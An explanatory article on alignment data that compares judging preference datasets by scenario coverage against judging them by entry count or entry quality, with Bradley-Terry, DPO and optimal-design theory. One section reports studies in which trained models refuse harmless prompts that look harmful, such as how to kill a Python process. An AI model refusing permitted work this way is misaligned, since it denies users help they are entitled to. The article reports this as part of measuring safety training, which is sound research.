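# Judging alignment datasets by the diversity of scenarios they cover, not by their number of entries

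## Alignment data and the problem of comparing two datasets

Alignment data is the set of examples that developers use to teach a language model how to behave. They use it after pretraining, the first stage of training, in which the model learns to predict text from a very large body of writing. A pretrained model can continue almost any document, but it doesn't reliably answer questions, follow instructions or refuse to help with crimes. Training on alignment data teaches it to do these things. Alignment datasets are small compared with pretraining datasets, ranging from thousands to millions of examples, and their publishers usually describe them by how many examples they contain.

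The number of entries in a dataset does not show how varied they are. Ten thousand examples might all concern medical questions, or they might range over medicine, tax, software and family quarrels. A scenario is a type of situation that a model may face, distinguished by features such as topic, user intent, setting and available tools. Scenario coverage is how much of a stated set of scenarios a dataset contains, and how evenly. Researchers disagree about whether coverage is a better guide to a dataset's quality than size, how to measure coverage, and how it affects the safety of the trained model.

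### Demonstrations and preference pairs

Alignment data comes in two main forms. A demonstration is a prompt together with a response for the model to imitate. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), which introduced OpenAI's early instruction-following model InstructGPT, includes a sample prompt requesting five ideas for regaining enthusiasm for one's career. That prompt and five sensible ideas from a paid labeller would make a demonstration. Supervised fine-tuning adjusts the model to make the labeller's text more probable, one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time.

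A preference pair is one prompt with two responses, one of them marked as better. Lambert's online textbook, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, gives an example in which the prompt asks for a short poem about a goldfish, with every sentence starting with the letter g. The better response follows the rule, and the worse one is a pleasant goldfish poem that ignores it. The mark is only relative. Lambert notes that both responses may be wrong, and that a model can still learn from the less wrong one. Preference pairs also suit human labellers, who find it much easier to pick the better of two answers than to write a good one.

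Learning from such marks requires some assumption about how they arise. Most work uses the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. It gives each response $y$ to a prompt $x$ a reward $r(x,y)$, a number for how good the response is, and sets the probability that a labeller prefers $y_1$ to $y_2$ at

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(u) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-u}}.$$

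The logistic function $\sigma$ turns a difference in reward into a probability. Two equally good responses give 50%, a difference of one point gives about 73%, and a difference of three gives about 95%. Only the difference matters, so adding ten points to the reward of every response to a given prompt leaves the probabilities unchanged. A preference pair is therefore direct evidence only about two responses to one prompt. The model's behaviour on other prompts depends on how it generalises, which is why the choice of prompts might matter so much.

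There are two common ways of training on these pairs. In the older one, developers first train a reward model, a network that takes in a prompt and a response and outputs a single number. They fit it to make the observed preferences as probable as possible under the formula above. They then use reinforcement learning to train the language model to produce responses with high reward, with a penalty for drifting far from the model they started with.

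Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, showed how to skip the separate reward model. Their method, DPO, rests on a piece of algebra. For the objective just described (high reward, limited drift), the best possible model has a known form, and rearranging it expresses the reward through the model's own probabilities:

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x).$$

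Here $\pi$ is the model in training, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the starting model and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. The awkward term $Z(x)$ depends on the prompt alone, so it cancels when one response's reward is subtracted from the other's. Let $s_w$ be the logarithm of the ratio $\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}}$ for the preferred response, and $s_l$ the same quantity for the other. The loss for a single pair, the number that training tries to make small, is then

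$$\log\big(1 + e^{-\beta (s_w - s_l)}\big).$$

Each update raises the probability of the preferred response and lowers that of the other, and the effect is stronger when the model ranks the two incorrectly. So a near-copy of a pair that the model already ranks correctly by a wide margin will barely change the model.

### What the size of a dataset counts

An entry is one row of a dataset, such as one demonstration or one preference pair. The number of entries doesn't show how many different questions a dataset covers, because one question can produce several entries, as a dataset from September 2026 illustrates. In *From Normative Frameworks to Alignment Data*, Sencar, Beka and colleagues (2026) set out to align a model with a framework drawn from Islamic ethics, theology and law. Seven experts in three teams spent about a year putting questions to several language models and marking the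 responses as great, acceptable or unacceptable. Where a model had failed, the experts wrote or approved a better response, and the researchers paired it with the rejected ones. So a question on which three models failed could yield three preference pairs, all with the same preferred response.

The result was 5,386 preference pairs from 2,243 prompts, an average of 2.40 pairs per prompt. The pairs contain 5,329 different rejected responses but only 2,357 different accepted ones. A catalogue would list a second dataset of 5,386 pairs, each with its own prompt, as equal in size, though it would contain more than twice as many prompts.

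Even the number of unique prompts can overstate how many scenarios a dataset covers, because a reworded question counts as a new prompt. Sencar and colleagues measured how similar each training prompt was to its nearest neighbour among the others, on a scale where randomly chosen prompts score about 0 and identical ones score 1. The median was 0.47 for the prompts from two of the teams and 0.72 for those from the third, whose members had often put the same question in different words.

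Other datasets have the same ambiguity to different degrees. MultiPref, which *ResponseRank* (2025) uses for training reward models, has 10,461 comparisons on 5,323 prompts, and four people judged each comparison. Its size could therefore be about 5,000 prompts, 10,000 comparisons or 42,000 judgements. For InstructGPT, labellers ranked between four and nine responses to each prompt, which gives 6 to 36 pairs per prompt, so its 33,000 ranking prompts would produce roughly 200,000 to 1.2 million pairs. Pairs from the same prompt were strongly correlated. When the researchers shuffled all the pairs together as separate entries, the reward model overfitted in a single pass through the data, learning those particular comparisons at the expense of new ones. Treating all the pairs from one prompt as a single unit fixed this and improved accuracy on new comparisons. This is an old result on an old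 model, but the correlation comes from how people collect the data, and collecting several pairs per prompt is still common.

Datasets with equal numbers of entries can also differ widely in their number of tokens. In *LIONs*, Yu, Wu and colleagues (2024) assembled 1.84 million demonstrations from seven public sources. One source, Deita-10k, supplied 0.51% of the entries and 8.51% of the tokens, while a set of mathematics problems supplied 20.96% of the entries and 10.14% of the tokens. An average Deita entry was thus about 34 times as long as an average mathematics entry, so comparing the two sources at equal numbers of entries would give the model trained on Deita far more text to learn from.

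Training steps, the number of times the model updates, can vary while the dataset stays fixed, because developers may go through the same entries repeatedly. InstructGPT's supervised stage used sixteen passes over its demonstrations, while Sencar and colleagues made one pass over theirs. Yu and colleagues varied steps and entries separately, training a small model with DPO on 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000 pairs. For a given set of pairs, extra steps soon stopped helping, and larger sets raised the level at which this happened. They also found that 100,000 randomly drawn pairs beat every 10,000-pair subset they had picked by quality, length or prompt diversity. Size therefore has some effect, so anyone who wants to test coverage fairly has to hold size fixed and specify which kind of size they mean.

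### Diversity of what?

"Diversity", like "size", is an ambiguous word. It generally means how much a dataset's entries differ from one another under some stated measure, but writers on alignment apply it to at least four things.

Scenario diversity is the variety of situations that the prompts describe. The demonstration prompts of Sencar and colleagues are spread very unevenly across nine broad topics, with 42.1% on theology and 3.1% on economics and finance.

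Diversity of responses is the variety among the responses that labellers compare for a given prompt. It can matter a good deal by itself. Because responses are cheap to generate but expensive to label, Han, Goyal and Ma (2026), in *Which Pairs to Compare for LLM Post-Training?*, generate a large pool of responses for each prompt and then choose which pairs to send for labelling. With the same number of labels and no new scenarios, their choices produced better models than the usual rules of thumb did.

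MultiPref used 227 annotators, and half of its judgments came from people with a graduate degree in the relevant field. A wider pool of annotators adds more views of what makes a good response. This is different from adding more scenarios, although the two can be linked. In the Islamic ethics dataset, 79.6% of a prompt's ten nearest neighbours came from the same team as the prompt, compared with the 39.4% expected by chance. Each team tended to write about its own subjects, so dropping a team would have narrowed the range of scenarios as well as opinions.

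Finally, diversity can refer to a trained model's outputs, as when a user asks for a story ten times and wants ten different stories. *Diverse, not Short* (2025) cites several studies finding that alignment tends to reduce this diversity. *Know Thy Reasoner* (2026) likewise found the widest range of responses in base models, which have only been pretrained, and a narrower range in their instruction-tuned counterparts. Whether the loss is bad depends on the task. *Beyond One Output* (2026) reports that the practitioners interviewed wanted variety for creative writing and consistency for facts. A dataset could cover a huge range of scenarios and still produce a model that answers each of them the same way every time.

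The dispute over coverage and size is about scenarios, but responses matter too because labeling another pair of responses to an old prompt uses budget that could have gone to a new prompt. Wu (2026), in *Data Optimization for LLMs*, a survey of the field, treats redundancy and lack of diversity as separate defects, since a dataset can be free of repeated text and still lack meaningful variation.

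### Better for what?

Two datasets can be ranked only by a particular result, and for safety that is usually the attack success rate, the share of harmful or adversarial test prompts that draw an unsafe response. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, argue that the term means different things from one study to the next, and sometimes within a single study. Some testers try each prompt once, while others sample many responses and score only the most promising one. The harmful prompts also differ, as does the human or automated judge that decides what counts as unsafe. A rate of 10% in one paper and 20% in another may therefore be due entirely to differences in testing, not in the models. To compare two datasets, a tester has to attack the models trained on them with the same prompts and number of attempts, and use the same judge for both.

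A model that refused everything would have an attack success rate of zero, so testers also need to measure over-refusal, which is refusing a harmless request because it looks harmful. In *Discern Truth from Falsehood*, Lu, Xu and colleagues (2026) give the example of a programmer asking how to kill a Python process. They trained three small models on 20,000 ordinary demonstrations plus 1,000 refusals of harmful prompts. The two larger models, with seven and eight billion parameters, came to refuse more than 90% of harmful prompts, but they also came to refuse more than 20% of harmless prompts that looked harmful, and the two rates rose together during training.

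*The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff* (Al Hasan and Biswas, 2026) found no fixed trade-off between safety and usefulness across 21 open-weight models, many of them now old. Over-refusal and compliance with harmful prompts were almost uncorrelated (r = −0.032). On one benchmark, Qwen-2.5-7B over-refused 0.80% of the time and complied with 0.16% of harmful prompts, while Airavata-7B did badly on both, at 40.70% and 11.70%. These results are compatible with those of Lu and colleagues, who followed individual models through one training recipe, whereas Al Hasan and Biswas compared the products of many recipes. Something in the recipe evidently lets a model avoid the trade-off. The choice of data is a plausible candidate, although their comparison cannot separate its effect from that of the training method.

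The choice of test prompts also matters. A new prompt is out-of-distribution only if it is unlike anything in the training data in a respect that matters. Sencar and colleagues wrote 150 new prompts to test their models, and none appeared word for word in the training set. Yet they covered familiar topics, and were almost as similar to the training prompts as the training prompts were to one another (a median similarity of 0.45 against 0.50). On these test prompts, expert judges preferred the model trained with the new demonstrations to the baseline in 51.3% of judgments and preferred the baseline in 14.4%. Adding the 5,386 preference pairs brought a further gain too small to distinguish from chance. Results like these are good evidence of how a model handles familiar topics, but they don't show what it would do in a kind of situation its makers never thought of, and much of the worry about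 safety concerns such situations.

Researchers disagree about what would make one of two equal-sized datasets better, and for what purpose. Wu found no agreed definition of data quality; some researchers count diversity as part of it and others treat it as a separate property. One position is that coverage matters most, because another example of a familiar scenario mostly repeats what the model could already have learned. Another is that the content of each entry matters most. Its defenders can cite *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), in which 12 million uncurated preference pairs added almost nothing to a reward model, while 290,000 curated pairs were enough to beat the best earlier open model. Some critics accept that breadth may be valuable but argue that current diversity scores do not measure the right thing. The most sceptical position is that even well-measured breadth does not reliably help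 with new kinds of failure.

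## The case for judging a dataset by the scenarios it covers

People who judge alignment data by its coverage argue that one more example of a familiar scenario adds little, and that a model has no direct evidence of what to do in a scenario with no examples. On this view, a developer with ten thousand preference pairs about medication doses and none about self-harm should collect the next hundred labels on self-harm. Both claims follow from a simple statistical model of preference learning, which also shows when they fail.

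### How much one preference pair can teach

Suppose that the reward of a response is a weighted sum of features. A feature is any number that describes a prompt and response together, such as how accurate the response is, or whether it gives a lethal dose to somebody who asked for one. Write $\phi(x,y)$ for the list of features and $w$ for the unknown weights, so that $r(x,y) = w^\top \phi(x,y)$. With $z = \phi(x,y_1) - \phi(x,y_2)$, the Bradley-Terry formula becomes

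$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma(w^\top z).$$

This is ordinary logistic regression with $z$ as the input, as Shen, Sun and Ton point out in *Reviving The Classics* (2025), so the standard theory of logistic regression applies. Its central quantity is the information matrix, which measures how precisely a set of pairs determines the weights:

$$\mathcal{I} = \sum_i p_i (1-p_i)\, z_i z_i^\top.$$

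Here $p_i$ is the probability that the first response wins pair $i$. The factor $p_i(1-p_i)$ reaches its maximum of 0.25 when labellers would split evenly, and falls to about 0.05 when 95% of them would agree. Shen and colleagues compare a lopsided pair to a chess game between a world champion and a beginner, which teaches a spectator little about either player. The factor $z_i z_i^\top$ has a direction as well as a size, and a pair carries information only about the direction in which its two responses differ.

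Now take a new pair of responses with feature difference $v$. When there are many training pairs, the variance of the estimated reward difference is about

$$v^\top \mathcal{I}^{-1} v.$$

If $n$ training pairs all point along $v$, this variance falls in proportion to $1/n$, so each further pair reduces it by less. If no combination of the training differences adds up to $v$, the matrix has no inverse in that direction and the variance is infinite, which means that every value of the reward difference fits the data equally well. The preference data then doesn't determine what a real model will do. Anthropic has suggested that in such cases models fall back on what they learned in pretraining.

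A feature that depends only on the prompt is the same for both responses, so it cancels from $z$. So in this model, a new topic counts as a new scenario only if it changes what makes one response better than another. Ten thousand questions, each on a different subject, could all train a single weight, such as the weight on accuracy.

### A worked example

Suppose there are four types of scenario: coding questions, medical questions, requests for help with fraud, and conversations with someone in crisis. The types are independent, meaning that each has one feature of its own. Also suppose that the responses in every pair differ by one unit of that feature and are close enough in quality for $p$ to be near one half. Of two datasets with 1,000 pairs each, Set A has 970 coding pairs and 10 pairs of every other type, while Set B has 250 pairs of each type.

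Each pair contributes 0.25 to the information about its own type, so a type with $n$ pairs has a variance of $4/n$. In Set A that is 0.004 for coding and 0.4 for each of the others. In Set B it is 0.016 for all four. The average depends on how often each type comes up when people use the model:

| Situation | Set A | Set B |
|---|---|---|
| Independent types, all equally common in use | 0.301 | 0.016 |
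| Independent types, as common in use as in Set A | 0.016 | 0.016 |
| All four types share one feature | 0.004 | 0.004 |

With equal use, Set A's average variance is about 19 times Set B's. Suppose one response to a person in crisis is half a point better than another, so that 62% of labellers would choose it. A reward model fitted to Set A's ten crisis pairs would rank the two responses wrongly about one time in five, while one fitted to Set B's 250 crisis pairs would do so less than one time in ten thousand. Adding one crisis pair to Set A reduces the variance for crisis conversations by 0.036, about 8,600 times as much as adding one coding pair reduces the variance for coding.

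If the four types instead come up in use in Set A's own proportions, both datasets have a weighted average variance of 0.016, because the three types that Set A is very imprecise about make up only 3% of use. The average is lowest when the number of pairs of each type is proportional to the square root of how often the type comes up, which here means about 766 coding pairs and 78 of each other type. That dataset has an average variance of 0.0066, less than half that of Set A or Set B. So even a developer who knows that one type will dominate use should collect a more even mix of data than the use itself.

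If all four types share one feature, every pair is evidence about the same weight, so the balance between types makes no difference. But if each type has its own weight, there are four weights to learn, even if they are similar, and each needs its own data unless the training method favours similar weights.

The value of balance therefore depends on where people will use the model and how much the scenarios have in common. In safety training, frequency of use is also a poor weight by itself, because some mistakes do much more harm than others, and this difference is much of the case for coverage. If 97% of a product's conversations are about code and 1% are about each of the three rare types, but a mistake in any rare type does 97 times as much harm as a mistake in coding, then all four types deserve equal weight.

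### Choosing which comparisons to collect

Statisticians have long studied how to choose measurements so that a fixed number of them gives the most information, a subject known as optimal design. Mukherjee, Lalitha and colleagues (2024), in *Optimal Design for Human Preference Elicitation*, applied it to human feedback. In their setting there are $L$ questions, each with several candidate answers. Every answer has $d$ known features, its reward is linear in them, and a person who sees a question gives each of its answers a score with independent random noise. Before collecting any scores, the designer decides how often to ask about each question, choosing the frequencies that maximise the determinant of the information matrix. Mukherjee and colleagues proved that after $n$ rounds, with probability at least $1-\delta$, the largest prediction error for any question is at most of order

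$$\frac{d^2 + d\log(1/\delta)}{n},$$

where the error for a question is the sum of squared errors over its answers. They proved similar results for people who rank the answers.

This bound does not depend on the number of questions, $L$. A list of a million questions is no harder to learn than a list of a hundred if the answers have the same number of independent features, $d$. The best design needs at most $d(d+1)/2$ different questions, which is ten when there are four features. The theorem strongly supports the coverage view, although it concerns features, not topics.

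Mukherjee and colleagues also give an example in which uniform sampling does badly. All but one of the $L$ questions have identical features, and the remaining question has a feature found in no other. Uniform sampling picks this odd question only once in $L$ draws on average, so the guarantee the researchers can derive for it worsens in proportion to $L$. The optimal design uses half its rounds on the odd question.

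Half is a lot for a question that may hardly ever come up. The design demands it because the theorem concerns the worst error over all questions, however rare they are in use. Han and colleagues, whose method for choosing which responses to compare came up earlier, use a criterion that takes expected use into account. They measure how far a DPO-trained model falls short of the best possible one on the usual objective (high reward, limited drift), and show that for large enough $n$ the shortfall is, up to constants,

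$$\frac{1}{n}\,\operatorname{tr}\!\big(F\,\Sigma_D^{\dagger}\big).$$

The matrix $\Sigma_D$ is the average of $zz^\top$ over the pairs the designer sends for labelling, and the dagger marks an inverse over the directions that comparisons can identify. $F$ measures how strongly the best model's behaviour depends on each direction, on the prompts it is expected to receive. The shortfall is large when behaviour depends heavily on a direction that few of the pairs cover. Minimising this expression for four otherwise similar independent types gives the square-root rule.

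The upper bound is for DPO, but a matching lower bound, averaged over the possible true rewards, holds for any way of learning from the same labels. A better algorithm therefore can't make up for badly chosen comparisons, at least under the theorem's assumptions. These include smooth, bounded features, a best model that lies within the class being trained, and a single best fit to the data. The theorem also assumes that the candidate responses to each prompt differ in every direction that matters, and that the design gives each such direction some weight. If the candidates are near-duplicates, some directions can't be learned no matter how many labels the developer buys.

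In simulations with twelve features, Han and colleagues reduced the shortfall by 4% to 44% compared with the method of Mukherjee and colleagues at the same number of labels. They also used the criterion to choose 175 prompts from a pool of 1,000 film-review prompts to train GPT-2-large, and got more reward for a given amount of drift than with the first 175 prompts in the pool. GPT-2-large is a small, old model and the first 175 prompts are a weak baseline, so the experiment mainly shows that the criterion can work outside a simulation.

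### Coverage conditions

In the theory of reinforcement learning, coverage has a narrower meaning. It concerns whether the data contains the responses that a trained model might give. Song, Swamy and colleagues (2024), in *The Importance of Online Data*, used it to compare DPO with reinforcement learning from a reward model. Their strongest condition, global coverage, requires a constant $C$ such that, for every possible model $\pi$,

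$$\max_{x,y} \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} \le C,$$

where $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the starting model, which also produced the responses in the dataset. Giving every response a probability of at least $1/C$ under the starting model is enough to meet the condition. If it holds, and the reward that DPO implicitly learns has a mean squared error of $\varepsilon$ on the data, the trained model falls short of the best one by at most order $C\sqrt{\varepsilon}$.

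Without global coverage, there is no guarantee. The proof uses three responses, two of which are in the data. A model can fit the data closely while assigning those two slightly too little probability and the remainder to the third. Because the starting model never produces the third response, the penalty for drifting from the starting model becomes infinite. A real language model assigns every string of tokens some tiny probability, so it technically satisfies the condition, but $C$ is then so large that the guarantee is worthless.

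Reinforcement learning with a reward model needs less coverage than DPO. If the reward model's outputs are bounded, it is enough for the data to cover the responses of models that stay close to the starting model, because training generates fresh responses and applies the drift penalty to them. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026), a theoretical review, treats this difference as established and uses it to explain why reinforcement learning has done better than DPO when preference data lacks diversity.

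A larger dataset doesn't remove the problem. *Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) analyses DPO as though the dataset were infinitely large, and still concludes that a dataset fixed in advance is unlikely to provide enough coverage for the strongest models. Good average accuracy isn't sufficient either. In *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023) showed that a model trained to maximise the usual estimate of a linear reward can fail, even though the estimate converges to the true reward. Training favours responses with high estimated rewards, including those whose rewards are overestimated because there is little data on them. A pessimistic version of the estimate gives better models, again under coverage assumptions.

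These results all concern missing responses to known prompts, and they assume that prompts in use come from the same distribution as prompts in training, so they support scenario coverage only by analogy. But missing scenarios are harder to repair than missing responses. Reinforcement learning can generate responses that the dataset lacks, but it normally takes its prompts from the dataset, so it can't add a scenario that nobody included.

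So far the problem with poor coverage has been imprecision, which more data of the right kind would fix. An uneven mix can also change the answer that a model converges to. Under the Bradley-Terry assumption, some training objectives have the same optimum however the developer samples the responses to compare. In *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment*, Chen, He and colleagues (2026) call this property fragile and show how it fails for Identity Preference Optimization, a relative of DPO that does not assume Bradley-Terry preferences. With this method, a response gains probability according to its average win rate against the responses in the data. Suppose response A narrowly beats both B and C, while B beats C almost every time. If most of the sampled responses are copies of C, then B has the best win rate and gains more probability than A, even with unlimited data. Chen and colleagues proved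 that, for some sets of responses with a consistent ranking, the sampling can put the best response anywhere from first place to second-to-last. Their theorem covers a single prompt, but a similar bias can arise between scenarios, because a reward model too simple to fit them all will mostly fit the common ones.

### Real prompts against synthetic ones

If the value of a scenario depends on use, a dataset can do worse by covering the wrong ones. In *Reward-aware Preference Optimization*, Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2025) compared two sets of preference pairs for training an eight-billion-parameter Llama 3 model. One set used prompts from a large collection of real conversations with chatbots, and the other used synthetic prompts. The same starting model wrote the responses for both sets. A much larger reward model picked the better responses and later scored the trained models, so training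 and testing used the same standard of quality.

On fresh prompts from the real conversations, the model trained on real prompts beat the starting model 70.5% of the time, compared with 67.3% for the model trained on synthetic prompts. On AlpacaEval, a separate benchmark with 805 prompts, the model trained on synthetic prompts did better, at 73.3% compared with 71.6%. The gaps are small, and the margins of error on AlpacaEval overlap. However, the model trained on synthetic prompts also had a higher average reward on that benchmark, and that difference is larger than the margins of error.

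Neither dataset is better in every respect. Prompts that differ from actual use somewhat lowered this model's performance on actual use and seem to have improved it slightly elsewhere. The result doesn't show whether breadth helps, because Sun and colleagues did not measure how varied either set of prompts was. The synthetic prompts may have been broader, or they may just have resembled AlpacaEval more closely. The scores also measure general quality, and losing three points in ordinary conversations might be acceptable if the model behaved better in rare dangerous ones. The comparison does support naming the intended scenarios before scoring a dataset's coverage of them.

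### What survives when the model learns its own features

Unlike a linear model with fixed features, a language model learns its features, and alignment training can change them. Examples of refusing to help with fraud might change how a model represents requests for help with weapons, in which case data on fraud would improve behaviour on weapons too. There is some evidence that different types of harm share a mechanism inside models. If they share enough of it, the last row of the worked example describes language models better than the first, and balancing a dataset across harm types achieves little.

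The formula also fails because a model with billions of weights and a few thousand preference pairs has far more unknowns than data. Its information matrix therefore has no inverse, whichever dataset the developer picks. Taken literally, the formula gives infinite variance in most directions for both Set A and Set B, yet trained models respond well to many prompts that were not in their training data.

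Sun, Shen and Ton (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, explain why this is possible. The original Bradley-Terry model estimates a separate score for each player. This suits a tournament such as Chatbot Arena, where 130 language models had taken part in more than 1.7 million comparisons. In reward modelling, each response is a player that usually appears in only one comparison. That gives $N/2$ comparisons for $N$ responses, but estimating separate scores would take at least on the order of $N \log N$. Reward models instead compute scores from embeddings, vectors that represent texts so that similar texts lie close together. A comparison between two responses therefore also affects the scores of similar responses. Some sharing between entries is always present, and preference learning wouldn't work without it. The worked example's independent types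 and its single shared feature are opposite extremes. Real scenarios lie somewhere in between, and a list of topic names doesn't show how much they share.

Two simulations by Song and colleagues show how much it matters whether responses share features. In one, they described 100 possible responses by 16 shared features and generated 10,000 comparisons among only 50 of them, leaving out the best response. Both DPO and reinforcement learning still raised the probability of the best response. The missing data did no harm because the 50 responses together spanned all 16 features. In the other simulation, the responses had no features in common. DPO still raised the average probability of the responses missing from the data, but the data did not constrain their rewards.

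The linear argument carries over best to the last layer of a reward model, which usually is linear: it multiplies a final embedding by a set of weights to get the reward. Zhang, Ton and colleagues (2024), in *Overcoming Reward Overoptimization via Adversarial Policy Optimization with Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation*, proved that with high probability the error in the reward of a given response is at most

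$$b\sqrt{e^\top M^{-1} e} + \text{constant}.$$

Here $e$ is the response's final embedding, given its prompt, and $M$ sums $ee^\top$ over the training responses, plus a small term that makes $M$ invertible. The expression under the root has the same form as the variance in the linear model, and it grows as a response becomes less like those in the training data. The proof assumes an infinitely wide network, and real networks are finite. In a more persuasive simulation with a known true reward, this quantity tracked the growing gap between true and estimated reward. A developer could therefore use it to look for scenarios where a reward model's estimates are unreliable, but the embeddings come from training and may place two different situations close together.

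Shen and colleagues tested whether last-layer features can also guide data collection. They compared eight rules for choosing which pairs to label, on two datasets of helpful and harmless dialogue, using embeddings from three models with two to eight billion parameters. Existing reward models supplied the labels in place of humans. Choosing pairs to maximise the determinant of the information matrix gave the most accurate and stable results for a given number of labels. They suspect that this rule worked because the embeddings were already close to linear features, and they caution that it depends on good embeddings. Their small reward networks took these embeddings as fixed inputs, so the experiment doesn't address the objection about a language model that changes its own features during training.

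Two of the losing rules bear on the coverage view because they favoured a wide spread of feature differences. They ignored the factor $p(1-p)$, so they could request labels for pairs whose outcome was already clear. The winning rule used the same features but also accounted for how evenly matched the two responses were.

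## The case for judging a dataset by what each entry teaches

A new scenario adds little to a dataset if its preference pair is flawed. The label may be wrong, so that training pushes the model in the wrong direction. The two responses may differ so obviously that the model already ranks them correctly, or so slightly that labellers can only guess. Or both may be poor, and the model learns to prefer one bad answer to another. People who judge datasets by what each entry teaches argue that, on a fixed budget, correcting these faults often improves a model more than adding scenarios does. They can accept that breadth is useful and still say that a developer with several thousand varied prompts should spend the next part of the budget on better responses and labels.

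### More prompts or more responses

Song, Yu and colleagues (2024) ran the most direct test in *Scaling Data Diversity for Fine-Tuning Language Models in Human Alignment*, comparing ways to divide a fixed amount of labelling between more prompts and more responses per prompt. They started from HH-RLHF, a set of conversations from Anthropic with two responses to each prompt, and used two older models to add two more responses per prompt. A budget of 48,000 labelled responses could then cover 24,000 prompts with two responses each, 16,000 with three, or 12,000 with four. They repeated the comparison with a budget of 6,000.

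The models, OPT-1.3B and LLaMA-7B, are small and long out of date. Song and colleagues trained them in two ways, either on the full ranking of responses or only on the top response as a demonstration. One reward model ranked the training responses, and a larger one scored the trained models:

| Model and training method | Labelled responses | Two per prompt | Three per prompt | Four per prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
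| OPT-1.3B, rankings | 48,000 | 53.78 | 54.67 | 55.30 |
| OPT-1.3B, rankings | 6,000 | 50.13 | 50.76 | 52.28 |
| OPT-1.3B, demonstrations | 48,000 | 52.63 | 54.18 | 55.06 |
| OPT-1.3B, demonstrations | 6,000 | 50.47 | 51.26 | 51.93 |
| LLaMA-7B, rankings | 48,000 | 55.16 | 55.89 | 57.50 |
| LLaMA-7B, rankings | 6,000 | 53.31 | 53.00 | 55.25 |
| LLaMA-7B, demonstrations | 48,000 | 54.63 | 55.53 | 56.13 |
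| LLaMA-7B, demonstrations | 6,000 | 53.80 | 53.74 | 55.05 |

Four responses per prompt beat two in all eight comparisons, by 1.25 to 2.43 points. The same held on harmlessness prompts alone, where OPT-1.3B trained on rankings at the larger budget scored 57.01 with two responses and 59.24 with four. GPT-4 also favoured more responses per prompt when it judged LLaMA-7B's outputs.

The datasets cost the same but contained different numbers of pairs. Four ranked responses contain six pairs, so 12,000 prompts with four responses gave 72,000 pairs, while 24,000 prompts with two responses gave only 24,000. The best of four responses also tends to be better than the best of two, which probably explains why the models that only imitated the top response improved as well. Both effects fit the view that the content of entries matters, but they make it hard to tell how much of the gain came from finer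 comparisons.

The experiment also says less about scenarios than it seems to. All the prompts came from HH-RLHF, in training and in testing, and the smaller sets were subsets of the larger ones. Going from 24,000 prompts to 12,000 probably removed few types of situation. Song and colleagues themselves concluded that the number of prompts is a poor measure of their diversity, and proposed

$$d = u\sqrt{m},$$

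where $m$ is the number of prompts and $u$ is the share of two-token sequences in the data that are distinct. This quantity tracked the reward scores more closely than $m$ did. Any measure with diminishing returns might have done so, since the scores themselves levelled off as the data grew. When the researchers used word overlap to choose 6,000 additional prompts in place of a random 6,000, five of six scores rose, by 0.07 to 0.87 points, and one fell by 0.44.

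More responses per prompt can also fail to help. Xiao, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Finding the Sweet Spot*, took prompts from UltraFeedback, a public dataset with about 60,000 prompts, and had four Llama and Mistral models write between 5 and 200 responses to each. They scored the responses with a reward model and, as is usual for DPO, paired the best response to each prompt with the worst. As the number of responses grew, one model's score on AlpacaEval 2 fluctuated, and the other three models' scores eventually fell.

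The rejected response caused the problem. If the scores for a prompt follow a bell curve, the worst of 5 responses is on average about 1.2 standard deviations below the mean, and the worst of 200 is about 2.7 below. A model soon learns to reject responses this bad, and under the DPO loss, a pair that the model already ranks correctly by a wide margin barely changes the model. Xiao and colleagues tested this by training 84 models on pairs from different points of the curve. With the best response as the preferred one, replacing the worst response with one about two standard deviations below the mean raised the length-corrected win rate of Llama-3-8B-Instruct from 43.1% to 48.1%. The other three models improved too. But pairs of two good responses did badly. The win rate was 34.6% when the preferred response was two standard deviations above the mean and the rejected one was one above.

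These results are compatible with those of Song and colleagues, who increased the number of responses per prompt from two to four and, when training on rankings, used every response in a comparison. Xiao and colleagues increased the number from 5 to 200 but kept one pair per prompt, so the extra responses only made that pair more extreme. When they instead paired the best of all the responses with the worst of five, performance rose fairly steadily up to 200 responses, apart from a slight drop at the end for one model. More responses therefore help only if the developer turns them into useful comparisons.

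### What a wrong label costs

*Towards Data-Centric RLHF* (Shen, Sharma and Qin, 2024) proposes three properties for comparing preference datasets, none of which involves topics. Scale is how much a reward model's accuracy improves when the number of training pairs doubles. Noise invariance is how much accuracy remains after the researchers swap the preferred and rejected responses in a random share of pairs. Information content is how different the two responses in a pair are, based on the similarity of their embeddings. The paper measures all three on four public datasets, using reward models with 350 million to 7 billion parameters.

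Doubling the data helped most for SafeRLHF, a safety dataset, raising accuracy on new pairs from the same source by 2.4% to 4.7%. On RewardBench, a general test for reward models, more data often brought no improvement, and 10,000 SafeRLHF pairs outperformed 140,000 from HH-RLHF. This is evidence against judging datasets by their number of entries, but it doesn't show that entry quality matters more than coverage. SafeRLHF was the best dataset for RewardBench's safety questions at every size, while UltraFeedback was best for chat and HH-RLHF for reasoning, so each dataset apparently did well on the kind of situation it covered.

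Shen and colleagues tested the effect of information content by comparing pairs of dissimilar responses with an equal number of random pairs. The dissimilar pairs often gave better accuracy for the smallest model, but made little difference for models with a billion parameters or more. Textual difference is only a rough guide to what a comparison teaches, because two responses can use very different words and be equally good.

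The effect of label noise, the share of pairs with the wrong response marked as better, is easier to work out. Suppose that labellers would prefer a response with probability $p$, and that a share $\varepsilon$ of the labels then flips at random. The probability that the dataset marks this response as better becomes

$$(1-2\varepsilon)\,p + \varepsilon.$$

With 30% of labels flipped, a 95% preference for the better response shrinks to 68%. That response is still preferred most of the time, so a reward model with enough data should rank the two correctly, though with less confidence. Shen and colleagues observed this drop in confidence, with predicted probabilities moving towards 50% as they flipped more labels.

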